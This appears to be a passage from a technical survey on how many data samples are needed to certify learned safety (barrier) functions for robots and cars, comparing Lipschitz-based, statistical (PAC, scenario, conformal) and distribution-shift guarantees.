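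The method helps only modestly in higher dimensions. If C is a ball and h rises in proportion to the distance from its edge, integrating the required density over the ball shows that the method reduces the number of samples by at most a factor equal to the ratio of the largest permitted radius to the smallest, in any dimension. For c′ = 0.4 that ratio is about 18, so the 3.4 × 10¹⁸ grid points for twelve variables would fall to about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ at best.

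### Refining where the condition is tight

Adaptive refinement finds out during the check where large gaps are acceptable. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, analyse it for the problem of finding a function's maximum and proving how close the answer is. The same procedure can prove that q is never negative:

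1. Evaluate q at the centre of each cell. In a cell of radius r, q is at least the value at the centre minus Lr.
2. Split the cell where this lower limit is lowest, and evaluate q at the centres of the new cells.
3. Stop when every limit is zero or positive, or when q is negative at a centre.

Where q is about v, a cell of radius v/L is small enough. The number of evaluations is therefore roughly

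∫ (L/q(x))ⁿ dx

over the region. Take a unit cube with four variables and L = 1. If q is 0.05 everywhere, the integral is 160,000. If q is 0.05 on 1% of the volume and 0.5 on nearly all the rest, it is only about 1,600.

Bachoc and colleagues prove that no method that certifies its answer can do much better, even if it is designed with full knowledge of the function. Their lower bound is smaller by a logarithmic factor and by another factor that depends on how far the assumed L exceeds the true constant. A flat function is the hardest to certify, because a dip could be anywhere. A function that clears its margin by a wide distance at most states takes far fewer samples to check, but the usual training penalties stop rewarding an increase in q once it reaches γ.

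Adaptive refinement requires a known L, exact evaluations and a free choice of points. A computer with the equations of motion can evaluate q at any chosen point, but a driver can't put a car into an exact combination of position, angle and two speeds on request. Adaptive refinement is therefore better suited to checking a finished function than to collecting demonstrations.

### Data on a surface

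The dimension in these formulas can be smaller than the number of state variables. Reznikov and Saff show that for random points on a smooth s-dimensional surface, the covering radius shrinks as (ln N/N)^(1/s), regardless of the dimension of the surrounding space. On a curve of length ℓ, the expected radius approaches (ℓ/2) ln N/N. A set of 225 points would cover the states of a robot with twelve state variables at ε = 0.05 if the robot visited only states in a flat square of side 1.

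This saving assumes that the robot stays on the surface, and a push or a gust of wind can move it off. Such data also gives no guarantee under the theorem of Robey and colleagues. A surface has no thickness, so every demonstration is only ε from the edge of D, and the buffer between safe and unsafe points excludes every demonstration. Training has no states left where it could require h ≥ γ_safe, and the guaranteed part of C is empty.

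Fewer samples are enough when the mechanics confine the state to the surface, as when a gear forces two joints to turn together. The engineer can then describe the state with s numbers from the start. Otherwise, the demonstrations must include deviations and recoveries in all n directions, and the number of samples needed again grows with the power n.

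## What can be guaranteed from fewer samples if a small chance of failure is accepted?

Sample counts such as 3.4 × 10¹⁸ for twelve state variables arise because the samples must rule out every dip that the Lipschitz constant L allows, however small. An engineer who can tolerate a few bad states needs far fewer samples. The number needed to show that the barrier condition fails on less than 0.1% of states need not depend on n, and the argument does not use L.

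### A function fixed before the data

Suppose h is finished. Draw N states independently from some distribution, for example uniformly over the covered region D, and check the condition at each. If the violation probability is V, they all pass with probability (1 − V)^N. If V were ε or more, that probability would be at most

(1 − ε)^N ≤ e^(−εN)

Setting the right side equal to β gives the number of draws:

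N = ln(1/β)/ε

For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, the required number of draws is 13,816. If all of them pass, the violation probability is below 0.001 with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶. The required number is the same for a car with four state variables and a robot with forty.

The confidence refers to the draw of the data set. If h did fail on 0.1% of states or more, at most one data set in a million would fail to reveal it. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999% only triples N, while dividing the violation probability ε by ten multiplies N by ten. Statisticians call a guarantee with both a violation probability and a confidence probably approximately correct, or PAC.

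The test still gives a bound after a few violations. Dietrich and colleagues calculate it with a binomial tail inversion. After k violations in N draws, the bound is the largest V for which the probability of k or fewer violations is at least β. With 13,816 draws, one violation raises the bound from 0.001 to about 0.0012, and ten raise it to about 0.0025.

### Why the training data cannot serve as the test

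The derivation assumes that the set of bad states is fixed before the samples are drawn at random. Training reverses that order, because h is chosen to pass at samples already drawn. For example, if q is positive only very close to each training point, h passes at every sample, but its violation probability is almost 1.

The bound has to allow for every function that training might have chosen. If there are K of them, the chance that at least one bad function passes all N samples is at most K(1 − ε)^N, so

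N = (ln K + ln(1/β))/ε

is enough. A network with 1,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. With the same ε and β, N rises from 13,816 to about 22 million.

*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) questions several published proofs about barrier functions because they apply a bound for one fixed function to a function chosen from the data. It also corrects a theorem in an earlier paper that shares two of its authors, where the proof used the same samples at two stages.

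### Counting what training could have chosen

Most function classes are infinite, so K is no use for them. The VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) replaces it. Each function in the class sorts points into those that pass and those that fail, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can sort in every possible way. If this number is v, the bound that Wu and colleagues use is

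N ≥ (5/ε)(ln(4/β) + v ln(40/ε))

The guarantee holds for every function in the class at once, so it applies to whichever one training picks, even if that is not the best one.

The scenario approach needs fewer samples but assumes more. Training must be a convex optimisation problem with m unknown weights, in which every sample contributes one constraint. At most m of the constraints then determine the solution, and removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. The other samples therefore act almost like a separate test set. The formula is

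N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + m)

The table applies both formulas to a function that is linear in its weights and has a VC dimension of at most m. As before, ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶.

| Method | 10 weights | 200 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test set, no violations | 13,816 | 13,816 |
| Scenario approach | 47,631 | 427,631 |
| VC dimension | about 606,000 | about 10.7 million |

The scenario approach's formula requires independent random draws, but the demonstrations in the planar example of Robey and colleagues lay on chosen circles and lines. The example would otherwise suit the approach, because it had 200 weights and a convex training problem.

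Although n does not appear in these formulas, m can depend on it. Wu and colleagues certify systems with two to seven state variables, with ε = 0.0025 and β = 10⁻⁶. Their scenario method uses 15,053 samples for two variables, 24,653 for four and 114,253 for seven. The count grows because their h is a polynomial with (κ + 1)ⁿ coefficients, where κ sets its degree. The published counts correspond to κ = 1, so the number of coefficients doubles with each added state variable, from 4 for two variables to 128 for seven. Wu and colleagues describe the sample count as independent of the dimension, which is true when the number of weights is fixed. With twelve variables, the same method would need about 3.3 million samples. That is still far fewer than 3.4 × 10¹⁸, though a polynomial this simple may not describe a good certified set.

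Neural networks are not convex in their weights, and their VC dimension is usually too large for a useful bound. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, use compression instead. Suppose that training on only k of the N samples would have produced the same network. For any particular choice of k samples, the remaining N − k are fresh. Counting all the choices gives a simple version of the bound:

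(number of ways to choose k from N) × (1 − ε)^(N−k) ≤ β/N

If 20 samples out of 10,000 determine the network, the violation probability is below about 1.6%, with β = 10⁻⁶. This bound does not depend on the number of weights. Rickard and colleagues use a more recent form of this theory, and their algorithm finds the determining subset while training the network. But the subset's size, k, is unknown until training ends, so the engineer cannot tell beforehand how much data will be enough.

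### Keeping some data aside

The holdout method avoids the problem by testing the finished function on samples not used in training. The simple formula then applies to any function, including a network of any size. The training data need not be random, so demonstrations along chosen routes are acceptable as long as the test states are drawn independently.

Dietrich and colleagues estimated sets of reachable states with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹. They found that splitting the data gave better bounds than the scenario approach on the same total of 3,000 samples.

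| System | Scenario approach, all 3,000 samples | Holdout, best split |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillator, 2 state variables | 0.035, in 22 minutes | 0.018, in 10–15 seconds |
| Quadrotor, 6 state variables | 0.051, in 5.5 hours | 0.019, in 35–50 seconds |

The scenario method was slow because it solved the training problem again with each sample removed in turn, to find which ones affected the result. The holdout method needs a reasonable split between training and test samples, though. With only 100 test samples, the oscillator's bound rose to 0.214.

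Conformal prediction, which earlier supplied bounds on sensor error, runs the same calculation in the other direction. Holdout fixes the threshold at zero and computes how often new states will cross it. Conformal prediction fixes the probability and computes a threshold. Give each test state a score equal to the amount by which it violates the condition, negative if it passes, and take the l-th largest of the N scores as the threshold. A new score exceeds it with probability at most ε, with confidence 1 − β, if

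P(at most l − 1 successes in N trials of probability ε) ≤ β

For l = 1, the threshold is the largest score, and the condition becomes (1 − ε)^N ≤ β, the formula for a test without violations.

MS, Dsouza and Prakash (2025) apply this to safety functions learned from demonstrations in *CPED-NCBFs*. They restate the three conditions of Robey and colleagues and replace the Lipschitz margins, which they consider too conservative, with conformal thresholds. If a threshold is positive, violations are too common, and they retrain the network with that threshold as its new margin.

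The guarantee applies only to the network that produced the scores, so each retrained network needs a fresh calibration set. After r rounds of retraining and recalibration, the chance that at least one guarantee is false may be as high as rβ. The theorem also contains a smaller error. It states a confidence of 1 − β for all three conditions together, but each condition has its own chance β of an unlucky calibration set, so the joint confidence is only 1 − 3β. Using β/3 for each condition fixes this with little downside.

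### A random state, a random trajectory, every state

All of these formulas count independent samples, and what the guarantee means depends on what the engineer samples. A guarantee from random states concerns the fraction of bad states, but a moving machine does not visit states at random. For example, suppose a car can use 1.8 metres of a lane's width, and the bad states form a strip 1.8 millimetres wide along the lane. The strip takes up 0.1% of the usable width, but every car that drifts from one side to the other passes through it.

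Wu and colleagues (2025) give a guarantee of this kind for systems with unknown dynamics and random disturbances, where each sample is one state together with the state that follows it. The probability that a random pair of state and disturbance fails is at most ε = 0.0025, which is 0.05 × 0.05. If more than 5% of states had a failure chance above 5%, that probability would exceed 0.0025. So for at least 95% of states, the system remains in the safe set at the next step with probability at least 95%. Wu and colleagues propose applying this guarantee repeatedly during operation, and they say it does not make every trajectory safe. I would go further and say that it does not limit the risk of any trajectory, because the system may drift into the other 5% of states and stay there.

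Drawing several disturbances for each state gives a stronger result. Wu and colleagues draw 45 disturbances for each of 3,764 states and again claim 95% safety for about 95% of states, but their premises imply a higher safety probability. For those states, all 45 disturbances pass with probability at least 0.8, so a single disturbance passes with probability at least 0.8^(1/45), or about 99.5%.

An engineer can get a guarantee about whole trajectories by sampling whole trajectories. In *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020) start an unknown system from random states and require the certificate's condition to hold with a margin γ along each recorded trajectory. A trajectory counts as a violation if the condition fails at any moment. Their bound on the chance that a new trajectory violates the condition shrinks roughly as the number of effective parameters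 divided by the number of trajectories. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) also samples whole trajectories, but it uses conformal prediction and adds up the violations at all steps into one score per trajectory.

A trajectory then counts as one sample, however many states it contains. The simple formula requires 13,816 independent trajectories, or about 230 hours of driving if each lasts a minute. The guarantee covers one-minute trajectories from the same distribution of starting states. Whole trajectories also fail more often than single states. When Dietrich and colleagues tested an estimated tube of trajectories, 138 of 1,500 left it at some moment, which gave a bound of 14.4%.

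A guarantee for each step can cover longer journeys if it holds at every state. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, obtain one for systems with known dynamics and unknown random disturbances, such as gusts of wind. They sample only the disturbances. For each sampled gust, a solver enforces the barrier condition at all states in the safe set, and the scenario formula then limits the chance that a new gust breaks it anywhere. Since each gust is independent of the current state, a system that starts where h is positive stays there for k steps with probability at least

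(1 − ε)^k

At ten steps per second and ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.55 after one minute and 0.002 after ten minutes. To keep it at 0.999 for one minute, ε must be about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, which requires 29 million sampled gusts for a function with 10 weights.

Wu and colleagues' VC bound for the same problem is weaker because it holds separately for each state fixed in advance. With the same data set, the bound may hold at one state and fail at another. A trajectory visits many states, so they do not extend the bound beyond one step.

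### From most states to every state

A Lipschitz constant can turn a statement about most states into one about all of them. The idea is that a set of small volume cannot contain a large ball. Boffi and colleagues use it to convert their bound on the violation probability into a bound on the size of the violating region, and *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* adapts their lemma to barrier functions. For uniform draws from a region of volume 1, the argument runs as follows:

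1. Every draw satisfies q ≥ γ, so with confidence 1 − β, the states where q < γ have a total volume below ε.
2. A ball of radius r has volume v_n rⁿ, so no ball inside that set has a radius above (ε/v_n)^(1/n).
3. As explained earlier, a negative value of q anywhere implies such a ball of radius γ/L. If γ/L is larger than the radius in step 2, q is therefore never negative, at least where the ball lies wholly inside the region.

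The exponential cost returns in step 2. The table shows this for a unit cube with γ/L = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶.

| State variables | Largest ball of failing states that ε = 0.001 allows | ε needed to exclude radius 0.05 | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.0079 | 1,760 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 450,000 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 170 million |
| 12 | 0.5 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.2 × 10¹⁶ |

With twelve variables, the largest ball that fits in the cube has radius 0.5 and touches every face, but it fills only 0.03% of the volume. A violation probability of 0.001 therefore allows failure everywhere in that ball.

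Corners raise these counts by a factor of up to 2ⁿ. With this factor included, a grid covers the cube with fewer points in all four cases, and its coverage does not depend on a random draw. The bridge is useful mainly when the engineer cannot choose where to sample, for instance because the samples come from a machine that starts at random.

*Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* states that its sample count grows exponentially with the dimension, and identifies tighter bounds on the violation probability as a possible improvement. Its bound of 7 ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)) is easy to tighten somewhat, since for β = 10⁻⁶ it needs about 2.5 times as many samples as the simple formula. But the exponential lower bound of Dietrich and colleagues would still apply to any tighter bound. They conclude that removing the violation probability alone takes about as many samples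 as also removing the chance that the guarantee fails.

### Choosing between the two kinds of guarantee

Samari and colleagues sort the guarantees in their 2026 survey into three categories: those that are statistical, those based on Lipschitz continuity, and those that rely on a known structure, such as monotonicity. The third category can avoid both the chance of failure and the need for many samples, but only for systems that have the structure.

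The case for statistical guarantees is strongest when the equations of motion are unknown. The Lipschitz constant is then only an estimate, with no stated confidence. A holdout test needs only independently sampled states and a way to observe violations, and it works for a network of any size. Its guarantee depends on the sampled states resembling those that arise in use.

Zaker and colleagues argue the opposite. Earlier methods for networks of connected machines guaranteed safety only with some probability, while theirs places samples deterministically and guarantees safety with certainty if the Lipschitz constants are correct. They also learn a certificate for each machine separately, so the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension of one machine rather than that of the whole network. They note that an earlier paper that treated the system as a whole had case studies with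 at most two dimensions.

For a learned safety function with known dynamics, the two kinds of guarantee work well in sequence. The scenario computation of Wu and colleagues took 0.2 seconds on 15,053 samples, so a quick statistical test can reject a bad function before anyone attempts a proof. A proof is worth the effort when the machine will run often enough for rare failures to matter. A bound of 0.001 on the violation probability per journey still allows an average of 1,000 violations in a million journeys, and lowering that bound to one in a billion would take 13.8 billion independent test journeys without a violation.

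## When do the guarantees hold for states unlike the data?

Suppose an engineer has certified a lane-keeping function with demonstrations from dry summer roads, and the car now has to drive in winter. The car may encounter states between the recorded ones, or states far from all of them, such as a long slide. It may encounter the same states but spend more time near the edge of the lane. Or the road may be icy, so the same steering angle in the same state has a different effect.

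| Change | Lipschitz guarantee | Statistical guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| New states between the data points | Holds at every state | Holds for random draws from the tested distribution, not for a particular state |
| States outside the covered region D | None | None, unless the tested distribution included them |
| Same states, different frequencies | Holds | Weakens or fails |
| Different dynamics or sensors | Holds if the error bounds Δ cover the change | Fails |

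The inequality q(x) ≥ γ − Lε was derived for states between data points. *Learning Input-Constrained Funnel Controllers from State Trajectory Data* (2026) extends the idea to a safe region that changes with time, called a funnel. Every state near the funnel's edge must have a data point within time τ and distance ε, and L(τ + ε) must be smaller than the margin. The data can be sparse in the middle of the funnel.

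A claim about every state still holds when some states become more common, but a violation probability V can change a lot. If no set of states becomes more than κ times as likely as before, the new violation probability is at most κV. For example, if the violating states are a strip near the lane's edge with probability 0.1%, and winter drivers enter it 20 times as often, the violation probability rises to 2%. Without a limit on κ, it could rise to 100%. Samari and colleagues use "out-of-sample" for guarantees that extend to unobserved data, but a state can be missing from the sample and still come from the same distribution.

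Ice is different because it changes q itself, even at recorded states, so an expert's input that worked there on a dry road may no longer work. The guarantee can still hold if the error bounds on the dynamics and the sensors are large enough to cover the change. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) calls this guarantee "exactly as strong as the model-error bound itself", so if the bound is only probable, the guarantee is too. A statistical test makes no allowance for the change, because all its results came from the system before it changed.

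A learned filter may still help on a changed machine. *CrossSafe* (2026) trained one safety filter for several robot bodies. The filter reduced the collision rate from 64.1% to 39.8% on bodies used in training, and to 49.8% on bodies left out of training. On one of the five left-out bodies, the average collision rate did not fall.

### How far a margin reaches

Suppose that q equals m at a data point x_i and that L is a valid Lipschitz constant. Then

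q(x) ≥ m − L‖x − x_i‖

which is zero or positive up to a distance of m/L. With m = 0.05 and L = 2, the data point certifies a ball of radius 0.025.

Without further information, the value m at a data point x_i and the Lipschitz constant L cannot certify any state outside the ball of radius m/L around x_i. The function m − L‖x − x_i‖ has the right value at x_i and the right Lipschitz constant, and it is negative outside the ball. With many data points, the certified region is the union of their balls. This region can't be enlarged either, because the maximum of these functions over all the data points matches the data, respects L, and is negative everywhere outside the union. If L holds only within a distance ε of a data point, the certificate stops at ε, even when m/L is larger.

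The same limit applies to the machine. Let the state be a single number x that must not exceed 10, let the input u lie between −1 and 1, and let the data cover the range from 0 to 5. Consider two systems:

- System A follows ẋ = u everywhere.
- System B follows ẋ = u up to x = 5, and ẋ = u + 0.5(x − 5) beyond it.

The two systems agree on all the data. At x = 8, system A can turn back. System B drifts outward at 1.5 and full reverse can offset only 1 of that, so it will pass 10 whatever the controller does. A method that receives only the data and a slope limit of 0.5 must give the same result for both systems, so it cannot certify x = 8 as safe. At x = 5, full reverse moves either system inward at a rate of 1. Dividing this rate by the slope limit gives a certified distance of 2, which extends to x = 7, the point where system B becomes unable to turn back.

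Any claim about x = 8 needs an added assumption, for example that the drift does not grow with x. The theorem of Robey and colleagues assumes instead that the equations are known, which lets the engineer calculate q at x = 8 and start a new ball there without a demonstration. But equations are usually checked against data too, and a tyre model that fits small steering corrections may be wrong in a slide.

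### The runs that began outside the ring

Smoothness is one possible added assumption, and Robey and colleagues credit it for the planar runs that started well outside D and still converged to C. In each run, the system started at (−r, 0) and the controller's target path was a circle of radius r. At r = 0.3, where the circle lies inside C, the filtered system followed it. At the other radii, the system moved to C instead.

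This recovery was easy because the system multiplies each input by x² + 1 for its own coordinate, which is never zero, and the example states no limit on the inputs. Wherever the slope of h is not zero, some input therefore satisfies the barrier condition, however badly h describes safety there. Since α(h) = h, a negative h must then rise towards zero at least exponentially fast. Along the paths in the runs, h slopes up towards C without a flat spot that would trap the system. This is expected near the ring, because training made h fall steeply at the ring's outer edge and a smooth function cannot level off at once. The lane-keeping car has much less freedom to follow the slope because its steering limit is narrow.

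All the runs also began left of the origin, where the geometric safe set S has no limit. None tested whether h is negative at an unsafe starting state.

This h must have the wrong sign somewhere. A weighted sum of cosines is almost periodic, so its values recur arbitrarily closely at distant places across the whole plane. Since h is at least 0.1 on the demonstrated circles, it is also positive at some states outside S. With 200 random frequencies, the guaranteed recurrences are probably extremely far away, though h may also be positive much closer. The runs are decent evidence that the filter recovers from moderate excursions on this system, but not that a positive h far from the data means safety.

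### The controller chooses the states

A test distribution covers the states visited under an earlier controller. Adding a safety filter changes the controller, so the robot visits different states. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes this problem for vision-language-action models, which control robots from images and written instructions. The demonstrations do not include the filter's corrections, so these corrections can lead the robot to unseen states, where the model's actions are unreliable and the robot fails at its task. The paper proposes collecting more diverse demonstrations.

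*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) instead changes the filter so that it keeps the robot on the path its controller intended. Reactive filters such as control barrier functions often push the robot off that path. Task success was 68% higher than with reactive filters in simulation and 37% higher on hardware. These figures measure the controller's performance, but a safety function tested only on undisturbed driving would face the same unfamiliar states if a filter pushed the robot off its path.

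The theorem of Robey and colleagues addresses this problem for h. The filter keeps the system in C, which lies inside D, so the system never leaves the region where the proof applies. This holds whichever controller is used with the filter and however often the filter intervenes. The proof requires no assumption about how often states occur. This is the strongest reason to prefer a Lipschitz guarantee when the controller may change.

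The system can still be outside C if it starts there, or if model or sensor errors exceed their bounds. It can also leave C if no input satisfies both the safety condition and a second requirement, such as avoiding another car, or if the state omits something important, such as brake temperature.

Another cause is the computer, which updates the input at intervals while the proof assumes continuous control. If the state moves no faster than B and the input stays fixed for a time τ, q can fall by L_q Bτ before the next update. To be safe, the filter must find an input with at least that much to spare. This changes the condition on the covering radius to

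ε ≤ γ/L_q − Bτ

provided that L_q holds for every input the filter may choose. The permitted radius shrinks by the distance that the system can travel between updates. With γ/L_q = 0.025, B = 1 and τ = 0.01, it falls to 0.015.

### Planning inside a trusted domain

When the equations of motion are unknown, the engineer can learn a model and plan only where the model is accurate. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, define such a trusted domain with a Lipschitz constant L_err for the difference between the true dynamics and the model. If the model's error is at most e at the data points, and the data cover the domain with radius ε, then everywhere in the domain the error is at most

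Δ = L_err ε + e

In their one-dimensional illustration, L_err = 0.1919, ε = 0.3633 and e = 0.1161, so Δ is about 0.186.

The domain is a union of balls of radius r around recorded pairs of state and input. The planner uses only pairs at least Δ inside the domain's edge, so that an error of Δ cannot carry the machine out of the domain. If L_err is below 1 and r is larger than e/(1 − L_err), then Δ is smaller than r, and the planner can use any pair within r − Δ of a recorded pair.

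Errors could still add up over many steps, so at each step the controller chooses the input that the model predicts will return the machine to the plan in one step. Only the error from the latest step remains, and the machine stays within Δ of the plan throughout. This correction requires at least as many inputs as state variables. A robot arm with a speed command for every joint has enough inputs, but the lane-keeping car, with one input and four state variables, does not.

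Knuth and colleagues estimate three Lipschitz constants with the extreme-value method and use the upper end of a confidence interval for each. With 97.5% confidence in each constant, they calculate a probability of 0.975³, or about 93%, that the plan is safe for all time. This figure is less reliable than it appears, because the extreme-value method is weak with finite samples and because the algorithm repeats the estimate as it enlarges the domain and stops when the estimate is low enough, which favours underestimates.

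The simulated results are good. The table compares the largest distance from the plan for a planner that uses the trusted domain and for an ordinary planner that ignores it. Both planners used feedback.

| System | Δ | Worst error, trusted domain | Worst error, ordinary planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planar system, 2 state variables | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.2 |
| Quadrotor, 6 state variables | 0.134 | 0.008 or 0.011 (the paper gives both) | 153 |
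| Robot arm, 7 joints | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.27 |

Feedback raised the average of the largest errors from 4.3 to 10.6 for the ordinary quadrotor planner. The feedback relied on the model in places where the model was wrong.

With obstacles, the quadrotor had no collisions in 500 runs and the arm had none in 20. The arm's worst error in those runs was 0.107, below the Δ of 0.111. Its planner checked for collisions only at random positions within Δ of the plan, so the absence of collisions was observed but not guaranteed. The quadrotor model needed nine million training points. The arm model needed only 2,475 in the test without obstacles, because its data came from expert trajectories and small deviations around them.

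### Staying where the data are dense

A simpler idea is to estimate the density of the training data and forbid any action that leads to a low density. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) shows why this can fail. In its example, an agent can move left or right along a line. Moving right takes it through well-recorded states for as many steps as it plans ahead, and then to a state where every action is rare in the data. By then it is too late to turn back, because the data contain no leftward moves from there. This happens even if the agent has a perfect model of the dynamics and the density.

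Their remedy is to score an action by the lowest density that the system will have to pass through later. With P as the density of pairs of state and input, the score is

G(x, u) = min over future inputs of (max over time of −log P)

If G is at most −log c, some sequence of inputs keeps the density at c or above forever. The sets where G is below a threshold are therefore invariant, like the certified set of a barrier function.

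This guarantee holds for the exact G. A learned G has errors, and it is usually trained with a discount factor below 1, which weakens the guarantee over time. With a discount factor of 0.99, a threshold of c = 0.1 guarantees a density of only about 0.002 after 100 steps and about 10⁻¹⁵² after 500, before accounting for the other errors. A discount factor of 1 avoids this loss but requires an extra assumption about how the system settles.

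Kang and colleagues also note that a model may be inaccurate at states with a high density. A high density doesn't guarantee a nearby data point either. If the density is 0.1 around a pair described by four numbers, you need about 1.5 million independent draws for a 99% chance of a data point within 0.05 of the pair.

In tests on a simulated hopping robot, a lunar lander and a model of blood-sugar control, the method earned higher average rewards than planning with a plain density limit or with a limit on the disagreement among several models. The threshold has to be set carefully, because when it was too strict, the hopping robot stayed close to its data by standing still and achieved nothing.

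*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) combines this aim with the training penalties of Robey and colleagues. One network compresses camera images into a short list of numbers called a latent state, and another learns which actions the demonstrators tend to take. The method picks actions the demonstrators would be unlikely to take, predicts where each would lead after one time step, and labels the resulting state unsafe. It needs no recorded failures, but an unusual action from a state in the middle of the data may well lead to another familiar state, which is then wrongly labeled unsafe.

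The share of time spent in collision or out of bounds fell from 46.72% to 0.28% for a robot in a room, and from 81.00% to 1.56% for a car in a corridor. The strictest filter based only on the likelihood of actions left these shares at 2.48% and 8.78%, and it changed the controller's commands much more. Castañeda and colleagues state that their function has no invariance guarantee, because training encourages the barrier conditions only at a finite set of points. A covering radius and a Lipschitz constant would make it possible to extend the conditions from those points to nearby states, but both are difficult to bound for a latent state computed from images.

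A latent state can also resemble the training data when the real state does not. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model, a network that predicts how the latent state will change, on data in which a car never entered one of two forbidden zones. When the model predicted a path into that zone, the predicted car jumped to a safe place. The predicted states resembled the training data, so checking their density would not have revealed the error.

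One safety filter trains several predictors and measures how much they disagree about the effect of an action. It treats strong disagreement as a failure and steers away from it in advance. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. The failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with an earlier latent filter and 20% with the new one. The new filter intervened in 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the earlier one, and 8% of attempts ran out of time.

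The threshold for disagreement comes from conformal prediction on familiar data. This limits false alarms but not how many unfamiliar actions the filter misses, because the calibration data contain no such actions. In a test with a simulated car, raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%. Seo and colleagues therefore claim a guarantee for the detector on familiar data, but none for the system as a whole.

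Work from 2026 again uses margins and error bounds. According to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), a barrier function on latent states can protect the real system if it keeps a margin proportional to the error of the latent dynamics. This requires a latent state that retains the information relevant to safety, because a filter must accept both or refuse both when a safe and an unsafe situation produce the same latent state. *When World Models Lie* (2026) estimates the prediction error while the robot operates and plans for the worst case within that estimate. This approach was safer than existing methods in tests in simulation and on hardware.

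### Shifts of limited size

Sometimes the new states differ only a little from the old ones. The Wasserstein-1 distance W measures this shift. It is the smallest average distance one must move the old states to obtain the new distribution.

Pair each old state x with the new state x′ to which it moves. If a function q has Lipschitz constant L, its value changes by at most L‖x − x′‖ within each pair. Averaging over all pairs gives

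|average of q(x′) − average of q(x)| ≤ LW

If q averaged 0.30 in the test, L = 2 and W = 0.05, the new average is at least 0.20.

An average of 0.20 does not rule out negative values, so the violation probability needs a separate argument. Let r = m/L be the radius that a margin m certifies. If q is negative at x′, then either q was already below m at x, or the two states are more than r apart. At most a share W/r of the pairs can be that far apart, because otherwise the average distance would exceed W. Therefore

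new violation probability ≤ old probability that q < m + W/r

With r = 0.025 and W = 0.0005, a violation rate of 0.1% in testing gives a bound of 2.1% after the shift. The bound is useless once W reaches r. It is also too high if the shift is spread evenly across states, since moving every state by less than r adds no violations beyond the 0.1%.

Distributionally robust barrier functions build a similar allowance into the filter. Suppose q also depends on an uncertain quantity z, such as the speed of the car ahead, and the engineer has recorded many values of z. The filter requires the average of q to be at least zero under every distribution of z within distance W of the recorded distribution. This holds if the average of q over the recorded values is at least L_z W, where L_z bounds how fast q changes with z.

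The filter can limit failures as well as control the average by applying the requirement to the average of q over the worst 5% of cases. If that average is zero or positive, q is negative in at most 5% of cases. Using the worst 5% raises the allowance from L_z W to L_z W/0.05, which for L_z = 2 and W = 0.001 is an increase from 0.002 to 0.04. The radius W has to cover both a real change in the distribution and the difference between the recorded sample and the distribution it was drawn from.

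### Conformal prediction when the data respond to the controller

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) uses conformal prediction to check a neural safety filter for robots that interact with others. It warns that the guarantee may fail when the interaction shifts the distribution. For example, a pedestrian who steps out in front of a slow car may wait for a fast one, so a change in the car's speed can change how pedestrians behave.

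Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) review the existing remedies in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. Adaptive methods widen the prediction region after an error and narrow it after a success, but they guarantee only the average error rate over time, so several errors in a row can still occur, for example at a crossing. Other methods handle a change in how often inputs occur by giving more weight to calibration data that have become more likely, which requires an estimate of the change. Robust methods allow for the worst shift in the data distribution of a given size.

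Their own method is a robust one that calculates the size of the shift from the change in the car's plan. It works in rounds:

1. The car starts with a radius around the pedestrian's predicted path that is large enough to be safe, such as 2 metres.
2. It drives the same plan many times, and conformal prediction gives the radius that was actually needed.
3. Before changing the plan, the method uses Lipschitz constants of the car's and the pedestrian's motion to bound how far the pedestrian's path could move in response.
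4. It adds that distance to the radius and computes the new plan.

If the measured radius is 1.2 metres and the new plan could move the pedestrian by at most 0.2 metres, the next radius is 1.4 metres. Each plan needs its own data, and for a 5% chance of failure and 99% confidence, the formula requires at least 922 runs per round. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also derive conditions under which the radius and the plan stop changing. The weak point is the assumed Lipschitz constant for the pedestrian, since nobody has an equation for how strongly people react to a car.

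### How can anyone know the size of a shift?

The limit cannot be determined from the original data, for the same reason that system A could not be distinguished from system B using those data. It has to come from physical knowledge or new data.

Physical knowledge works when a change has a known cause with known limits, such as a car's load. A change in the controller's own plan is also known exactly, although other people's reactions to it are not.

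Measuring W from new data takes many samples. Even when nothing has changed, the Wasserstein distance between a sample of N states and the distribution it came from is roughly N^(−1/n), if the number of state variables n is greater than 2. Detecting a shift of 0.001 with six state variables would take on the order of 10¹⁸ states. An engineer who can draw states from the new conditions should usually run a holdout test there, which needs neither W nor L. The shift bounds are more useful before that test, when the engineer has to decide whether collecting data in the new conditions is safe.

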